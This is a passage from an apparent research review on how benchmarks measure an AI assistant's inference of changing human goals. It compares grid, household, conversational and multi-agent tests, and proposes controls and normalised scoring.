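In the grid task, a human wants to put two of eight objects next to each other, so there are 28 possible goals. At each step the model sees a picture of the grid and proposes two pairs. The household task is Online Watch-And-Help with NOPA's planner, ten guesses at a time, and a helper that can no longer see the whole home. The table shows speed-ups in percent:

| Source of the guesses | Grid | Household |
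|---|---|---|
| Random goal | 0.0 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3 4B before training | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3 4B after MindZero training | 23.0 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.0 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.0 | 17.7 |

Training also raised Qwen3 8B from −0.1 to 24.5 percent in the grid task, and Llama-3.1 8B from 1.7 to 17.4 percent in the household task. It raised Llama-3.2 3B only from 2.3 to 4.3 percent. That model couldn't produce a list in the required format, so the researchers first trained it on answers from the 8B model, and they suspect it learned to imitate the answers' poor quality as well as their format.

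The large models had no training for these tasks, and because the assistant works in real time, they had to answer without extended reasoning. Newer models may do better.

The grid comparison also favours MindZero, because only the trained model's instructions included the rule that the human always picks up the closer of the two objects first. If the human picks up the fourth-closest object, the rule leaves four candidates for the second object instead of seven. The trained model might have learned the rule from its 1,000 practice episodes anyway, so it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from including it in the instructions.

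The household result does not have this problem, but the test had only 16 episodes. Zhang, Lu and colleagues report no score for NOPA's own method of inferring goals or for a helper that knows the goal, so it is unclear how much of the possible gain the model achieved. In NOPA, a helper that knew the goal reached 129 percent, but it could see the whole home and worked on different episodes.

Twelve students then replaced the simulated human in four household tasks. They were 19.7 percent faster with the trained Qwen3 4B than alone, 23.4 percent faster with Gemini-3-Flash, and only 2.6 percent faster with the untrained Qwen3 4B. The difference between the trained model and Gemini-3-Flash wasn't statistically significant, though a study this small could easily miss a real one. The trained model did about as well with people as with the simulated human, which is more important evidence for the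 method than its exact rank.

#### Helping too early and too late

If an assistant waits too long, its speed-up falls towards zero. If it acts on a wrong guess, it can slow the person down, because it may get in the way or have to undo its own work. In one of the four tasks, people took 47 steps alone and 58 with the untrained model.

Keeping several guesses protects against acting too early. Training the model to give only its single best guess reduced the household speed-up from 19.1 to 10.3 percent. Keeping the list but removing the entropy part of the reward, a change that can make the model overconfident, reduced the speed-up to 5.2 percent.

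But an assistant can also revise its guess too often. In the grid task, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash changed their predictions so often that the helper kept turning around. It failed to pick up an object before the human had finished, so it did not speed up the task at all.

#### No change of goal

The human's goal never changes within an episode in either task. In the household task, the instructions even tell the model that the person will keep doing the same task and take everything to the same place.

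A model trained this way would probably be slow to detect a switch, like any assistant that assumes a fixed goal, because the reward measures how well the current goal explains all the actions since the start. The model also cannot give "first the table, then the dishwasher" as a single goal, since each guess can name only one task. The researchers could change the reward to give recent actions more weight, or to allow for switches as the predict and update method does.

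### Users who change their request

A user can tell a language model that they have changed their mind, and in most conversational tests of changing goals, the user does.

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) contains 315 customer-service tasks in banking, retail and air travel, most with an ordered list of goals. A simulated customer moves to the next goal after four turns on the same one, after a helpful answer, or when the assistant asks if there is anything else. One customer asks the bank to unlock a card and then disputes a charge. The second request doesn't replace the first, so nothing the assistant has learned goes out of date. The customers often announce a change of goal, and Rana and colleagues acknowledge that they don't test whether assistants can detect an unannounced one.

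The measure of recovery is also lenient. It counts a change as handled if the assistant acknowledges the new goal and doesn't transfer the customer to a human, even if it doesn't complete the task. On the new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92 percent of changes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79 percent, but Claude had the higher overall task score, 70 percent to GPT-4o's 60. Both models are now old, but the mismatch is a good reason not to rely on acknowledgement alone.

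#### IntentFlux and out-of-date requests

*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test called IntentFlux. It takes tasks with checkable answers, such as writing code or querying a database, and spreads each one over a conversation in which the user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements. For example, the user might ask for one programming language and later switch to another. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, plays the user and words each planned change. At the end, it asks for the final answer without repeating the current requirements.

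The test includes a withdrawn requirement only if following it would change the grade, so an assistant can't ignore the withdrawal and still get full marks. In the easy version, each requirement has at most one outdated value, and the user withdraws at most one extra requirement. In the hard version, both limits are five. The table gives the percentage of 125 tasks that each model solved completely:

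| Model | Whole task in one message | Easy conversation | Hard conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59 | 34 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58 | 37 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63 | 38 | 26 |
| GLM 5.2 | 58 | 37 | 23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61 | 38 | 22 |
| HY3 | 59 | 33 | 20 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64 | 45 | 19 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 59 | 29 | 23 |

Few real users would revise a request as often as those in the hard version, but even the easy version causes a large drop in performance. Conversation length alone doesn't explain the drop. In a control conversation with the same number of turns but no changes, the average score (with partial credit) was 0.73, compared with 0.78 for a single message and 0.47 for the matching conversation with changes.

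The user states every change in IntentFlux, so it tests whether an assistant can keep track of what the user has said, not whether it can infer a change. It mainly grades the final answer, so it can't show how long an assistant kept following an old request. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) has the same limit. It describes the conversation as a POMDP with a reward at every turn, but scores only the last turn so that it can check the result automatically.

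#### Drift-Bench++ and changes the user doesn't fully announce

*Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing inference in conversation. Its benchmark, Drift-Bench++, uses tasks from a simulated web shop and from retail and airline customer service. The user's first message is faulty; for instance, it may leave out a requirement or state a wrong one. The user may later change goals without fully saying so, and the assistant has to find out by asking questions or proposing a solution that the user rejects.

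A fixed set of rules determines what the simulated user wants, when this changes and what the user is willing to reveal. A language model only identifies what the assistant's question is about and puts the reply into words. This gives the designers more control over the user than if the language model made those decisions. Each question also uses up some of the user's limited patience, and a rejected proposal uses up more, until too little is left for another question and the assistant has to act on the information it has.

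A goal can change when the user's patience falls below a set level, or when a question from the assistant prompts the user to reconsider. The assistant can therefore influence which requirement changes. Asking more questions can't cause extra changes, because each task has a fixed number of opportunities for change.

The main experiment used DeepSeek-V4-Pro with different strategies for asking questions. These are some of the results for the web shop:

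| Strategy | Success (%) | Success after a goal change (%) | Staleness | Reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 52.5 | 45.9 | 9.7 | 4.2 |
| Asks, with no special method | 54.8 | 48.8 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| Belief Graph | 45.6 | 40.8 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Self-Evolving Playbook | 58.0 | 53.3 | 8.1 | 10.1 |

Staleness measures failures in which the assistant was still pursuing an abandoned goal. Reaction time is how long the assistant took to adapt after a change, measured only in successful episodes. Neither is a good measure of adaptation by itself. Belief Graph has the lowest staleness but fails most often, so its failures must usually have other causes. The assistant that never asks questions reacts fastest, partly because it uses no turns for asking, and the measure excludes its failed episodes.

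Asking made a much larger difference in the retail tasks, where success after a goal change rose from 33 percent without questions to 62 percent with the best strategy. The airline results varied too much to rank the strategies with any confidence.

Zhang, Chao and colleagues also examined 16,596 sessions from a commercial assistant. In 23.7 percent of the sessions on which two automatic judges agreed, what the user asked for differed in some way from what they wanted. These sessions needed more tool calls and received lower ratings. They included the kinds of goal change found in the benchmark, but 23.7 percent is not an estimate of how often users change their minds.

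Even in Drift-Bench++, the evidence comes from what the user says in reply to the assistant. The user does nothing else for the assistant to watch, so an assistant could do well here and still be unable to infer a goal from someone's movements in a kitchen. The tests differ as follows:

| Test | Does the goal change within an episode? | How the assistant can learn the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Watch-And-Help | no | watching a full demonstration |
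| Online Watch-And-Help, including MindZero's version | no | watching the person while helping |
| UserBench, another conversational test | no | asking about an incomplete request |
| AgentChangeBench | yes, to the next goal on a list | the user usually announces it |
| IntentFlux | yes | the user states every change |
| Drift-Bench++ | yes | asking, or having a proposal rejected |

### Knowing a goal and acting on it

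Psychologists use the term *theory of mind* for the ability to work out what others want, believe and intend. Many tests of this ability in language models describe a situation and ask a question about it, such as which object a person is about to pick up. A correct answer shows that the model can state the goal when asked, but not that it would use this information to help, or would update it without being asked.

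Zhang, Lu and colleagues measured both goal inference and helping in the same two worlds, a grid and a household. In the grid, Gemini-3-Flash answered 68 percent of two-choice questions about the human's goal correctly, well above the 50 percent expected from guessing, but its speed-up in the helping task was zero. In the household, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash scored almost the same on the questions, at 65 and 67 percent, but Gemini's speed-up was nearly twice as high. After MindZero training, the small Llama-3.2 model answered 78 percent of the household questions correctly, the best of the three trained models, while the version trained for helping had the smallest speed-up. This last comparison is weaker evidence because the two versions were trained separately.

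The best objection is that the helping score also depends on a separate planner, which decides what to do after the language model lists possible goals. Gemini's predictions in the grid might have been useful to a planner that stuck with one goal for several steps instead of reacting to every new list. The questions were also easier than the helping task, because the model had to choose between two answers rather than pick the right pair from 28. Some of the gap may therefore come from the planner or the harder choice rather than from an inability to use what the model knows.

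The objection is a good reason to keep question tests, which can help locate a failure. But they can't replace tests of behaviour, because the helping task requires the model to stay consistent from one step to the next, which a single question can't test.

IntentFlux offers separate evidence that knowing the current goal isn't enough. Qwen3.5 122B averaged 0.37 on conversations of medium difficulty. Adding a second program that kept a list of the user's current requirements raised this to 0.47. Replacing that list with the correct one left the model nothing to infer, but the score rose only to 0.55, still far below the 0.78 for the same tasks in a single message. The old requests were still in the conversation and may have continued to influence the answers even though the model had the correct list.

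## How to score goal inference, and what controls a test needs

An assistant can know the goal and still help badly, or appear helpful without having inferred anything. Many tests nevertheless report only the total reward that the human and the assistant earn together. Suppose two such pairs collect blocks on a coloured grid (the numbers here are invented). In the first pair, a fast human earns 55 points, and the assistant takes every block in its path, which adds 5 because the rewards are generous. In the second, a slow human earns 25 points, and the assistant identifies the right colour soon after every switch but adds only 10 because it takes long detours. The totals are 60 and 35, so the pair whose assistant ignored the human scores much higher.

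A test needs eight properties before its score is good evidence of goal inference:

| Property | What can go wrong without it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Inference is necessary | an assistant scores well without using the human's behaviour | a blind baseline |
| The evidence arrives in time | an impossible task looks like a weak assistant | an ideal observer's belief at each step |
| Simple rules have a published score | a simple trick passes for sophisticated inference | a copying baseline |
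| The ceiling is known | nobody can tell a good score from a poor one | an informed assistant |
| Hiddenness, switching and payoff vary separately | one cause of failure gets the blame for another | changing one setting at a time |
| The assistant's contribution is separate | a strong human hides a useless assistant | the human's score with an idle assistant |
| Partners, goals and switch times are new | a memorised routine passes for inference | partners, goals and timings kept out of training |
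| There are enough training runs | a lucky or unlucky run decides the result | several independent runs, with intervals |

### Doing well without looking

For several years, many researchers compared multi-agent learning algorithms on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC). Its 14 maps are small battles in which each agent controls one army unit and sees only part of the field. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained policies that received only the agent's identity number and the time step. These policies did as well as policies with the usual observations on several maps, and failed to learn anything good on only four. Each battle began with the same units in the same places, so agents could largely memorise a sequence of moves. When the researchers randomised the units and starting positions, the same kind of policy failed on every map.

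A test of goal inference needs a baseline trained in the same world with the same payoff but without information about the human's behaviour. The baseline's best policy may score quite well, for example by taking every block when the payoff is generous.

Agents that train together can also learn to ignore each other. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (multi-agent reinforcement learning), Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) built a game in which four agents each choose an action and predict what the others will choose. Agents that could see their neighbours' last actions scored 9.97 with memory and 9.59 without. Those that couldn't still scored 8.94 with memory and 9.23 without, because the group had settled on predictable habits. When the researchers replaced two of the four agents with fixed programs, every type's score fell to between 4.0 and 4.8.

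They then trained new agents alongside two fixed programs that repeated a cycle of actions from a random starting point. Agents with memory learned to use what they saw, while blind agents failed. The same learning method could therefore produce agents that used their observations when the task required it.

*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) is a larger follow-up audit by some of the same researchers. A Dec-POMDP is a problem in which several agents with different partial views have to cooperate. Across 37 scenarios from popular benchmarks, agents with memory did significantly better than agents without it in only 16. At the 5 percent significance level, chance alone would produce about two such results, so most of the 16 are real. In the other 21, success with these algorithms is weak evidence that agents can combine clues over time.

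A task may still need memory even if agents with memory do no better than agents without it. In the card game Hanabi, memory brought no significant gain, which the audit attributes to the algorithms' failure to use it well. Comparisons with a blind baseline are ambiguous in the same way. If a trained assistant only matches the baseline, either the human's behaviour doesn't help or the assistant hasn't learned to use it. The copying rule distinguishes these cases. In *ColorGrid*, the rule succeeded, which showed that the leader's behaviour was useful even though the trained followers made little use of it.

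#### What counts as blind

Hiding the human from view may not be enough to stop an agent from adapting to them. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained agents in the cooking game Overcooked with partners of varying competence. In one experiment, the agent saw only its own position, the direction it faced and what it was holding. With new partners, an agent with memory that had trained with many partners still made 9.43 soups per episode. One that had trained with a single partner made 5.8, and one without memory made 1.08. The first agent apparently adapted to its partner based on how its own work went.

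On the coloured grid, a follower that can't see the leader can still notice that a red block has vanished from a cell it didn't enter. A safer blind baseline would keep the leader visible but have it pursue a randomly chosen colour, unrelated to the one that earns points, in both training and testing. The board would look normal, but the leader's behaviour would contain no information about the goal. The comparison would then have to use only the follower's own points, because a leader pursuing the wrong colour earns less.

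### A score with two reference points

Given a blind baseline and an informed ceiling, the normalised score is

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{A - B}{I - B},$$

where $A$ is the average reward with the assistant being tested, $B$ the reward with the blind assistant and $I$ the reward with the informed one. The human, the world and the payoff have to be the same in all three. A score of 0 means that the assistant did no better than one that ignores the human, and 1 means that it did as well as one that knows the goal. A negative score usually means that it acted on wrong guesses or got in the way.

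Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Assistant | Total reward | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 30 | 0 |
| Assistant being tested | 42 | 0.60 |
| Copying rule | 46 | 0.80 |
| Ideal observer | 47 | 0.85 |
| Informed | 50 | 1 |

The tested assistant earns 84 percent of the informed assistant's total. If a faster human added 30 points to every row, that figure would rise to 90 percent, but the normalised score would still be 0.60. The assistant has inferred something, but a program a few lines long could score higher.

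The ideal observer knows how the human behaves under each goal and how often the goal changes, and it updates its belief with Bayes' rule. Its row shows how much an assistant could achieve from the evidence alone. The tested assistant gained 12 of the 17 points available from that evidence. The observer's belief also shows whether the task is feasible. If its probability for the true goal rarely passes 1/2 before the next switch, the map or the switch rate makes the goal too hard to infer. With real people, researchers have to estimate how each goal affects behaviour, so the ideal observer is only an approximation.

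The normalised score also makes results under different payoffs easier to compare. Suppose a follower on the coloured grid collects only the colour it infers is the goal, and is right nine times out of ten. With the earlier estimates of three and a half steps to a block of a given colour and two steps to any block, it earns 1.00 point per step under +4/−1 and 0.23 under +1/−1. Its inference is equally good in both cases, and its normalised scores are close, at 0.82 and 0.80.

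#### Choosing the reference points

The normalised score depends on the choice of baseline. In Woodward and colleagues' fruit-collecting game, with a penalty for moving, pairs scored 3.6 with the trained assistant and 4.0 with an informed one. The trained assistant's normalised score is 0.86 if the baseline is the principal playing alone (1.2), and 0.80 if it is a pair with a memoryless assistant (2.0). Neither baseline uses a fully blind assistant, and the weaker one inflates the score.

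The ceiling can fail too. Without the gradual penalty, *ColorGrid*'s informed agents ended with totals of about −1, no better than agents that do nothing, so the formula would divide by roughly zero. A positive gap may still be too small to be useful. If $I$ and $B$ differ by only 2 points, a one-point error in $A$ shifts the score by half the scale.

It helps to report two ceilings on performance. The first is the score of an assistant that is told the goal but uses the same learning method as the assistant being tested. The gap between their scores shows how much is lost by not knowing the goal. The second is the score of a well-designed planner that knows the goal, which shows how much reward the human and assistant could earn together in this world. If only the planner does well, the first problem to fix is learning to act.

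Researchers often use a different scale, *min–max normalisation*, which sets the lowest result in a comparison to 0 and the highest to 1. Hinckeldey and colleagues use it to average results over the five care tasks in Assistax. It is convenient for averaging, but a score of 0 no longer means "no inference", and adding one very poor algorithm raises the score of every algorithm between the extremes. Hinckeldey and colleagues also publish upper bounds on the reward, such as 1,000 for scratching and 2,000 when the patient's preferences count as well. They say no agent can reach these bounds in practice, so using them as $I$ would make every assistant's score too low.

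#### Who did the work

To measure how much the assistant contributes, researchers can subtract the human's score with an idle assistant from the pair's score. They should also report how many correct acts the assistant makes, because the count shows whether it acts on the right goal and the difference in scores shows whether this helps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant takes 12 blocks of the right colour but the pair's total rises by only 2. The human would have taken most of the other 10 anyway. Counting each agent's blocks separately would also reveal when one agent collects them all, an outcome that *ColorGrid* reports.

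### Changing one setting at a time

*ColorGrid*'s abstract describes the environment as especially hard when the goal is both hidden and changing. To support that claim, an experiment would have to compare four conditions under the same payoff and training method. They might produce these invented totals:

| | Fixed goal | Switching goal |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant knows the goal | 50 | 46 |
| Goal is hidden | 44 | 31 |

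Hiding the goal lowers the score by 6 points when the goal is fixed and by 15 when it switches. The extra 9 points are the effect of combining hiding with switching. *ColorGrid* has settings for all four conditions (visible or hidden, fixed or switching) but doesn't report them as a matched set. The fixed goal should still vary between episodes, since otherwise the assistant could learn it once and ignore the human. Repeating the comparison under a second payoff would show whether the difficulty comes from inference or from the penalty for exploring.

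Ellis and colleagues' extension of SMACv2 is a good example of a test that changes only the available information. The first agent to spot an enemy could always see it when it was in range, but each of the other agents could see it only with probability $p$. The algorithms sometimes came close to solving the task when $p = 1$, but struggled to do even modestly well when $p = 0$.

At first, though, changing $p$ made little difference. The environment also gave each agent a list of valid actions, which included an attack on an enemy only when that enemy was within range. The researchers suspect that agents favoured attacking because the list ruled out impossible attacks. The effect of hiding enemies became clear after the researchers removed the list and changed the battles slightly. A list of valid actions can also leak a goal. If a kitchen environment allowed the robot to fetch only ingredients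 in the current recipe, the list would reveal the recipe.

### What happens after a switch

The normalised score averages over the whole episode, so a test also needs measures of the steps after each switch. Suppose the goal changes from red to blue at step 60, and the follower then takes red blocks at steps 62 and 66, a blue one at 69, a red one at 72, and blue ones at 75, 79 and 83.

The follower's first correct act comes 9 steps after the switch, but this may have been luck, since a follower that picks colours at random is right a third of the time. A stricter definition of recovery is the start of three correct acts in a row, which a random follower has a 1 in 27 chance of making on a given try. By this definition, the follower recovers after 15 steps and makes three wrong acts first. For a similar reason, Ghose and colleagues recorded the robot's last wrong guess as well as its first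 right one.

Part of the delay comes from the human. If the leader needs five steps to reach a blue block, a follower that copies completed acts can't react sooner, so it makes sense to time the recovery both from the switch and from the human's first informative act. The second measurement can be judged against the ideal observer. In the earlier example with a switch rate of 1/48, the observer began to favour blue on the fourth step towards it, so an assistant that changed course on the fifth would be close to the best possible.

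To measure false reactions, researchers need episodes in which the goal stays the same. This is easy in a simulation, where they can copy the world at step 60 and change the goal in only one copy. Suppose the follower abandons red within 20 steps in 90 of 100 changed copies and in 30 of 100 unchanged ones. Its 90 percent detection rate is much less impressive given its 30 percent false-reaction rate.

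In some episodes the follower never recovers from a goal switch, or the goal changes again before it does. Averaging recovery time over only the successful recoveries leaves out these worst cases. Reporting the share of all switches from which the follower recovers within 5, 10 and 20 steps avoids this problem, as long as switches are at least 20 steps apart.

Mon-Williams and colleagues changed their agent's partner halfway through a 600-step episode. The agent could tell its partner whether to prepare ingredients or serve soup. The first partner was faster at preparing ingredients and the second at serving soup. After the change, soup production recovered in all three kitchens, and the agent moved its partner to serving soup.

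This is good evidence of adaptation, although the partner's skill changed, not the goal. The timing is a weakness because an agent with memory might have partly relied on it. Half of the training episodes had a change at a random point between 30 and 70 percent of the way through, and the test always put the change in the exact middle. Adding changes at 15 and 85 percent, along with episodes without a change, would have made the test stricter and let the researchers count false reactions.

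### A readout of the assistant's belief

A low score after a switch may come from a wrong belief or from bad actions based on a right one. A *goal readout* helps to separate the two. After training the assistant, researchers freeze it and record its memory at each step. They train a small second model, called a *probe*, to predict the human's goal from that memory, and then test the probe on new episodes. The combinations suggest different problems:

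| | Assistant pursues the right goal | Assistant pursues the wrong goal, or none |
|---|---|---|
| Readout is right | inference and action both seem to work | the problem is probably in choosing or carrying out actions |
| Readout is wrong | the assistant may have been lucky | the problem probably begins with the belief |

Mon-Williams and colleagues used linear probes, which can only add up weighted values from the agent's memory, to predict the partner's speed at each task. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, but they became more accurate as the agent gained experience with its partner.

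The agents had trained with PPO on the task reward, with no extra reward for modelling their partners. When agents couldn't decide which task the partner did, the probes were much less accurate, even less so than with agents that had trained with only one partner. An agent may therefore store little about its partner if the information wouldn't change what it does. A test of goal inference would create this situation if every goal called for the same help.

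A readout has several limits. The memory may contain information that the assistant doesn't use. In the 2026 audit by Tessera and colleagues, agents' actions depended statistically on their history in all 37 scenarios, including the 21 in which memory brought no significant gain. A powerful probe may do the inference itself. If the memory holds the colours of the last five blocks the leader took, the probe can learn to copy the latest one even if the assistant never does. Training the same probe on the memory of an untrained assistant shows how much of the accuracy comes from the probe. Even if a linear probe fails, the memory may still hold the goal in a more complicated form.

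A more direct check is to change the assistant's memory and watch what it does. For example, researchers could copy the memory from an episode in which the leader wanted blue blocks into an otherwise identical episode in which the leader wants red ones. If the assistant then heads for blue blocks, something in the copied memory affects its choice of goal.

### Removing, replacing and misleading the human

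Changing the human's behaviour is a simpler way to find out whether the assistant uses it. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), by the Cultural General Intelligence Team, developed a measure based on removing an expert. The environment is a three-dimensional version of GoalCycle, in which agents have to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. An agent plays with the expert present throughout, for the first half only, and not at all. The measure is

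$$CT = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(A_{\text{full}} + A_{\text{half}}) - A_{\text{solo}}}{E},$$

where the $A$ terms are the agent's scores in these three conditions and $E$ is the expert's score. An agent that ignores the expert gets about 0. One that follows perfectly but remembers nothing gets about 0.75, since it loses half of its score when the expert leaves halfway. One that also remembers the order perfectly gets about 1.

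In a simple world with four spheres, the measure rose to 0.75 during training and then approached 1. It later fell back towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising, because the agent had learned to find the order by experimenting and no longer needed the expert. The score alone would not have revealed this loss of social learning. When the researchers enlarged the worlds as the agent improved, the measure stayed above 0.7 throughout training.

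They also controlled for the possibility that the expert's presence simply made the agent more active. Each task had two equally good solutions, the correct order forwards and backwards, and the expert showed only one. The agent consistently went in the expert's direction, even after the expert had gone, so it had learned the order from the expert. For the final tests, they used worlds kept out of training and replayed recordings of a human player. Their best agent scored 0.85 on tasks with four spheres and no obstacles.

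The order in this game never changes, so an agent should remember it for as long as possible. When a goal can switch, an agent that loses sight of the human should act on what it last saw for only a limited time. On the coloured grid with payoffs of +1 and −1 and a switch rate of 1/48, an agent that was certain of the goal when it last saw the human should keep acting on it for 43 steps. If researchers remove the leader just after it reveals the goal, a good follower should keep collecting that colour for about that long and then stop. One that continues for 200 steps has probably not learned that goals change. It would be wise to remove the leader in some training episodes too, since a follower that has never been alone may behave oddly just because the situation is new.

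#### A human from another episode

Another control is to replace the human with a recording of one from an episode with a different goal. If the assistant relies on the human's behaviour, it should pursue the recorded human's goal and lose reward. If its score stays the same, it has another source of information or isn't using any.

But the recording has to make sense in the new world. On the coloured grid, a recorded leader would soon walk towards blocks that are no longer there. A live leader given the wrong colour would avoid this. The same change during training creates a blind baseline. Here, the follower has trained normally, so the experiment shows how it responds to misleading evidence.

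Researchers can also shuffle recordings after the event, as Tessera and colleagues did in their 2026 audit. One of their measures, *directed action information*, would take this form for a human $H$ and an assistant $R$:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} I\big(\tau^H_{t-1};\, a^R_t \mid \tau^R_{t-1}\big)$$

Here $\tau$ is an agent's record of observations and actions, and $I$ is the average information that the human's past gives about the assistant's next action, beyond what the assistant's own past gives. Estimates of $I$ are often above zero even when there is no real connection between the agents, so the researchers recalculated it after shuffling each agent's actions within an episode and used the result as a baseline.

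In 30 of the 37 scenarios, the measure exceeded the average shuffled value for at least one agent and algorithm. This is a lenient standard, because pure noise would exceed that average about half the time. A high value also doesn't show that the assistant knows the goal, since a follower that only trails the leader would get one too.

#### A switch that nobody can see

Finally, researchers can change the rewarded colour from red to blue while the leader continues to collect red. A follower that relies only on the leader should stay with red and lose points. If a follower moves to blue more often than in episodes without a change, it is getting information about the goal some other way, perhaps from a visible reward counter or a predictable sequence of switches. Researchers can also have the leader start collecting blue while red still earns the points, which should mislead a follower that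 infers the goal from the leader's behaviour.

### New partners and enough training runs

Keeping some goals out of training is easy when there are many, as with the houses in the Minecraft game. With only three colours, none can be kept back, so the test has to use new boards, new switch times and, above all, new leaders. In the prediction game, for example, agents that scored 9 or more together lost about half of their points with two unfamiliar partners. Changing how often the goal switches would also test whether the follower can adjust its expectations. A final test with people is still necessary because results with programs may not carry over to them.

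Researchers must also train the assistant more than once, because runs that differ only in their random seed can end very differently. Suppose a method succeeds in 30 percent of runs. One run would miss this 70 percent of the time, three runs 34 percent of the time and ten runs about 3 percent of the time. Looked at the other way, with a 95 percent confidence limit, the method's true success rate after no successes could still be as high as:

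| Runs, all failed | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |

The two complete failures in *ColorGrid*, each from a single run, are therefore weak evidence about how often IPPO would fail. Testing one trained follower on a thousand episodes would measure that follower's performance precisely, but wouldn't show what another training run would produce.

Recent studies have done better. Mon-Williams and colleagues tested their agents over 10 seeds, the 2026 audit trained with 10, and Hinckeldey and colleagues used 16. The last two also give 95 percent *bootstrap* intervals, which are calculated by repeatedly drawing a random sample of the runs, with repeats allowed, and averaging each sample. For a normalised score, researchers should recalculate $A$, $B$ and $I$ together for each sample, so that the interval includes the uncertainty in both reference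 points.

For its overall comparisons, the audit reports the *interquartile mean*, the average of the middle half of the results. This keeps one extreme run from dominating the average, but it can hide failures that matter to a user. In a single scenario with ten runs, two followers could stop collecting blocks without changing the interquartile mean. Plotting every run would show such failures.

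More runs on one benchmark can't correct a flaw in the benchmark itself. Ellis and colleagues recommend using several benchmarks, and they cite a 2022 review which found that papers on cooperative multi-agent learning at leading conferences most often used only one.

### The tests side by side

The table shows the reference points for several of the tests and what was new to the assistant in each. GoalCycle3D is the game from the cultural-transmission study.

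| Test | What the assistant isn't told | Change within an episode | Low reference | High reference | New at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorGrid | goal colour | random switches | copying rule, but no blind follower | informed mode, but not with the same frozen leader | no new leader |
| Cooking task | recipe | at most one switch | methods that assume a fixed goal | a run without mistakes | no new recipes |
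| Minecraft building game | house | none | human alone | expert human helper | houses and people |
| Fruit-collecting game | which objects count | none | principal alone, assistant without memory | informed assistant | tasks and people |
| Online Watch-And-Help | household goal | none | person alone, random goal | informed helper, in NOPA only | people |
| Assistax | nothing, since preferences are visible | none | lowest score in the comparison | upper bound on reward | 625 simulated patients |
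| GoalCycle3D | order of the spheres | none | agent without the expert | expert's score | worlds and recorded people |
| Overcooked with varied partners | partner's speed | one new partner, in one experiment | agent without memory | none | partners |

The original Watch-And-Help is left out because its assistant sees a complete demonstration before it starts to help. *ColorGrid* rejects it for the same reason. Among the conversational tests, IntentFlux provides a useful upper reference point by giving the same task in a single message, but its user states every goal change.

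The fruit-collecting game has the best pair of reference points, but its goal never changes within a game. In *ColorGrid* the goal switches at random, but the reference points are missing. They would be fairly easy to add. Training alongside the same frozen leader, a follower that knows the goal would give the ceiling, if training avoids the collapse seen under the full penalty. Under the +1/−1 payoff, the blind baseline would need no training, because the best blind follower takes no blocks and the pair earns what the leader earns alone.
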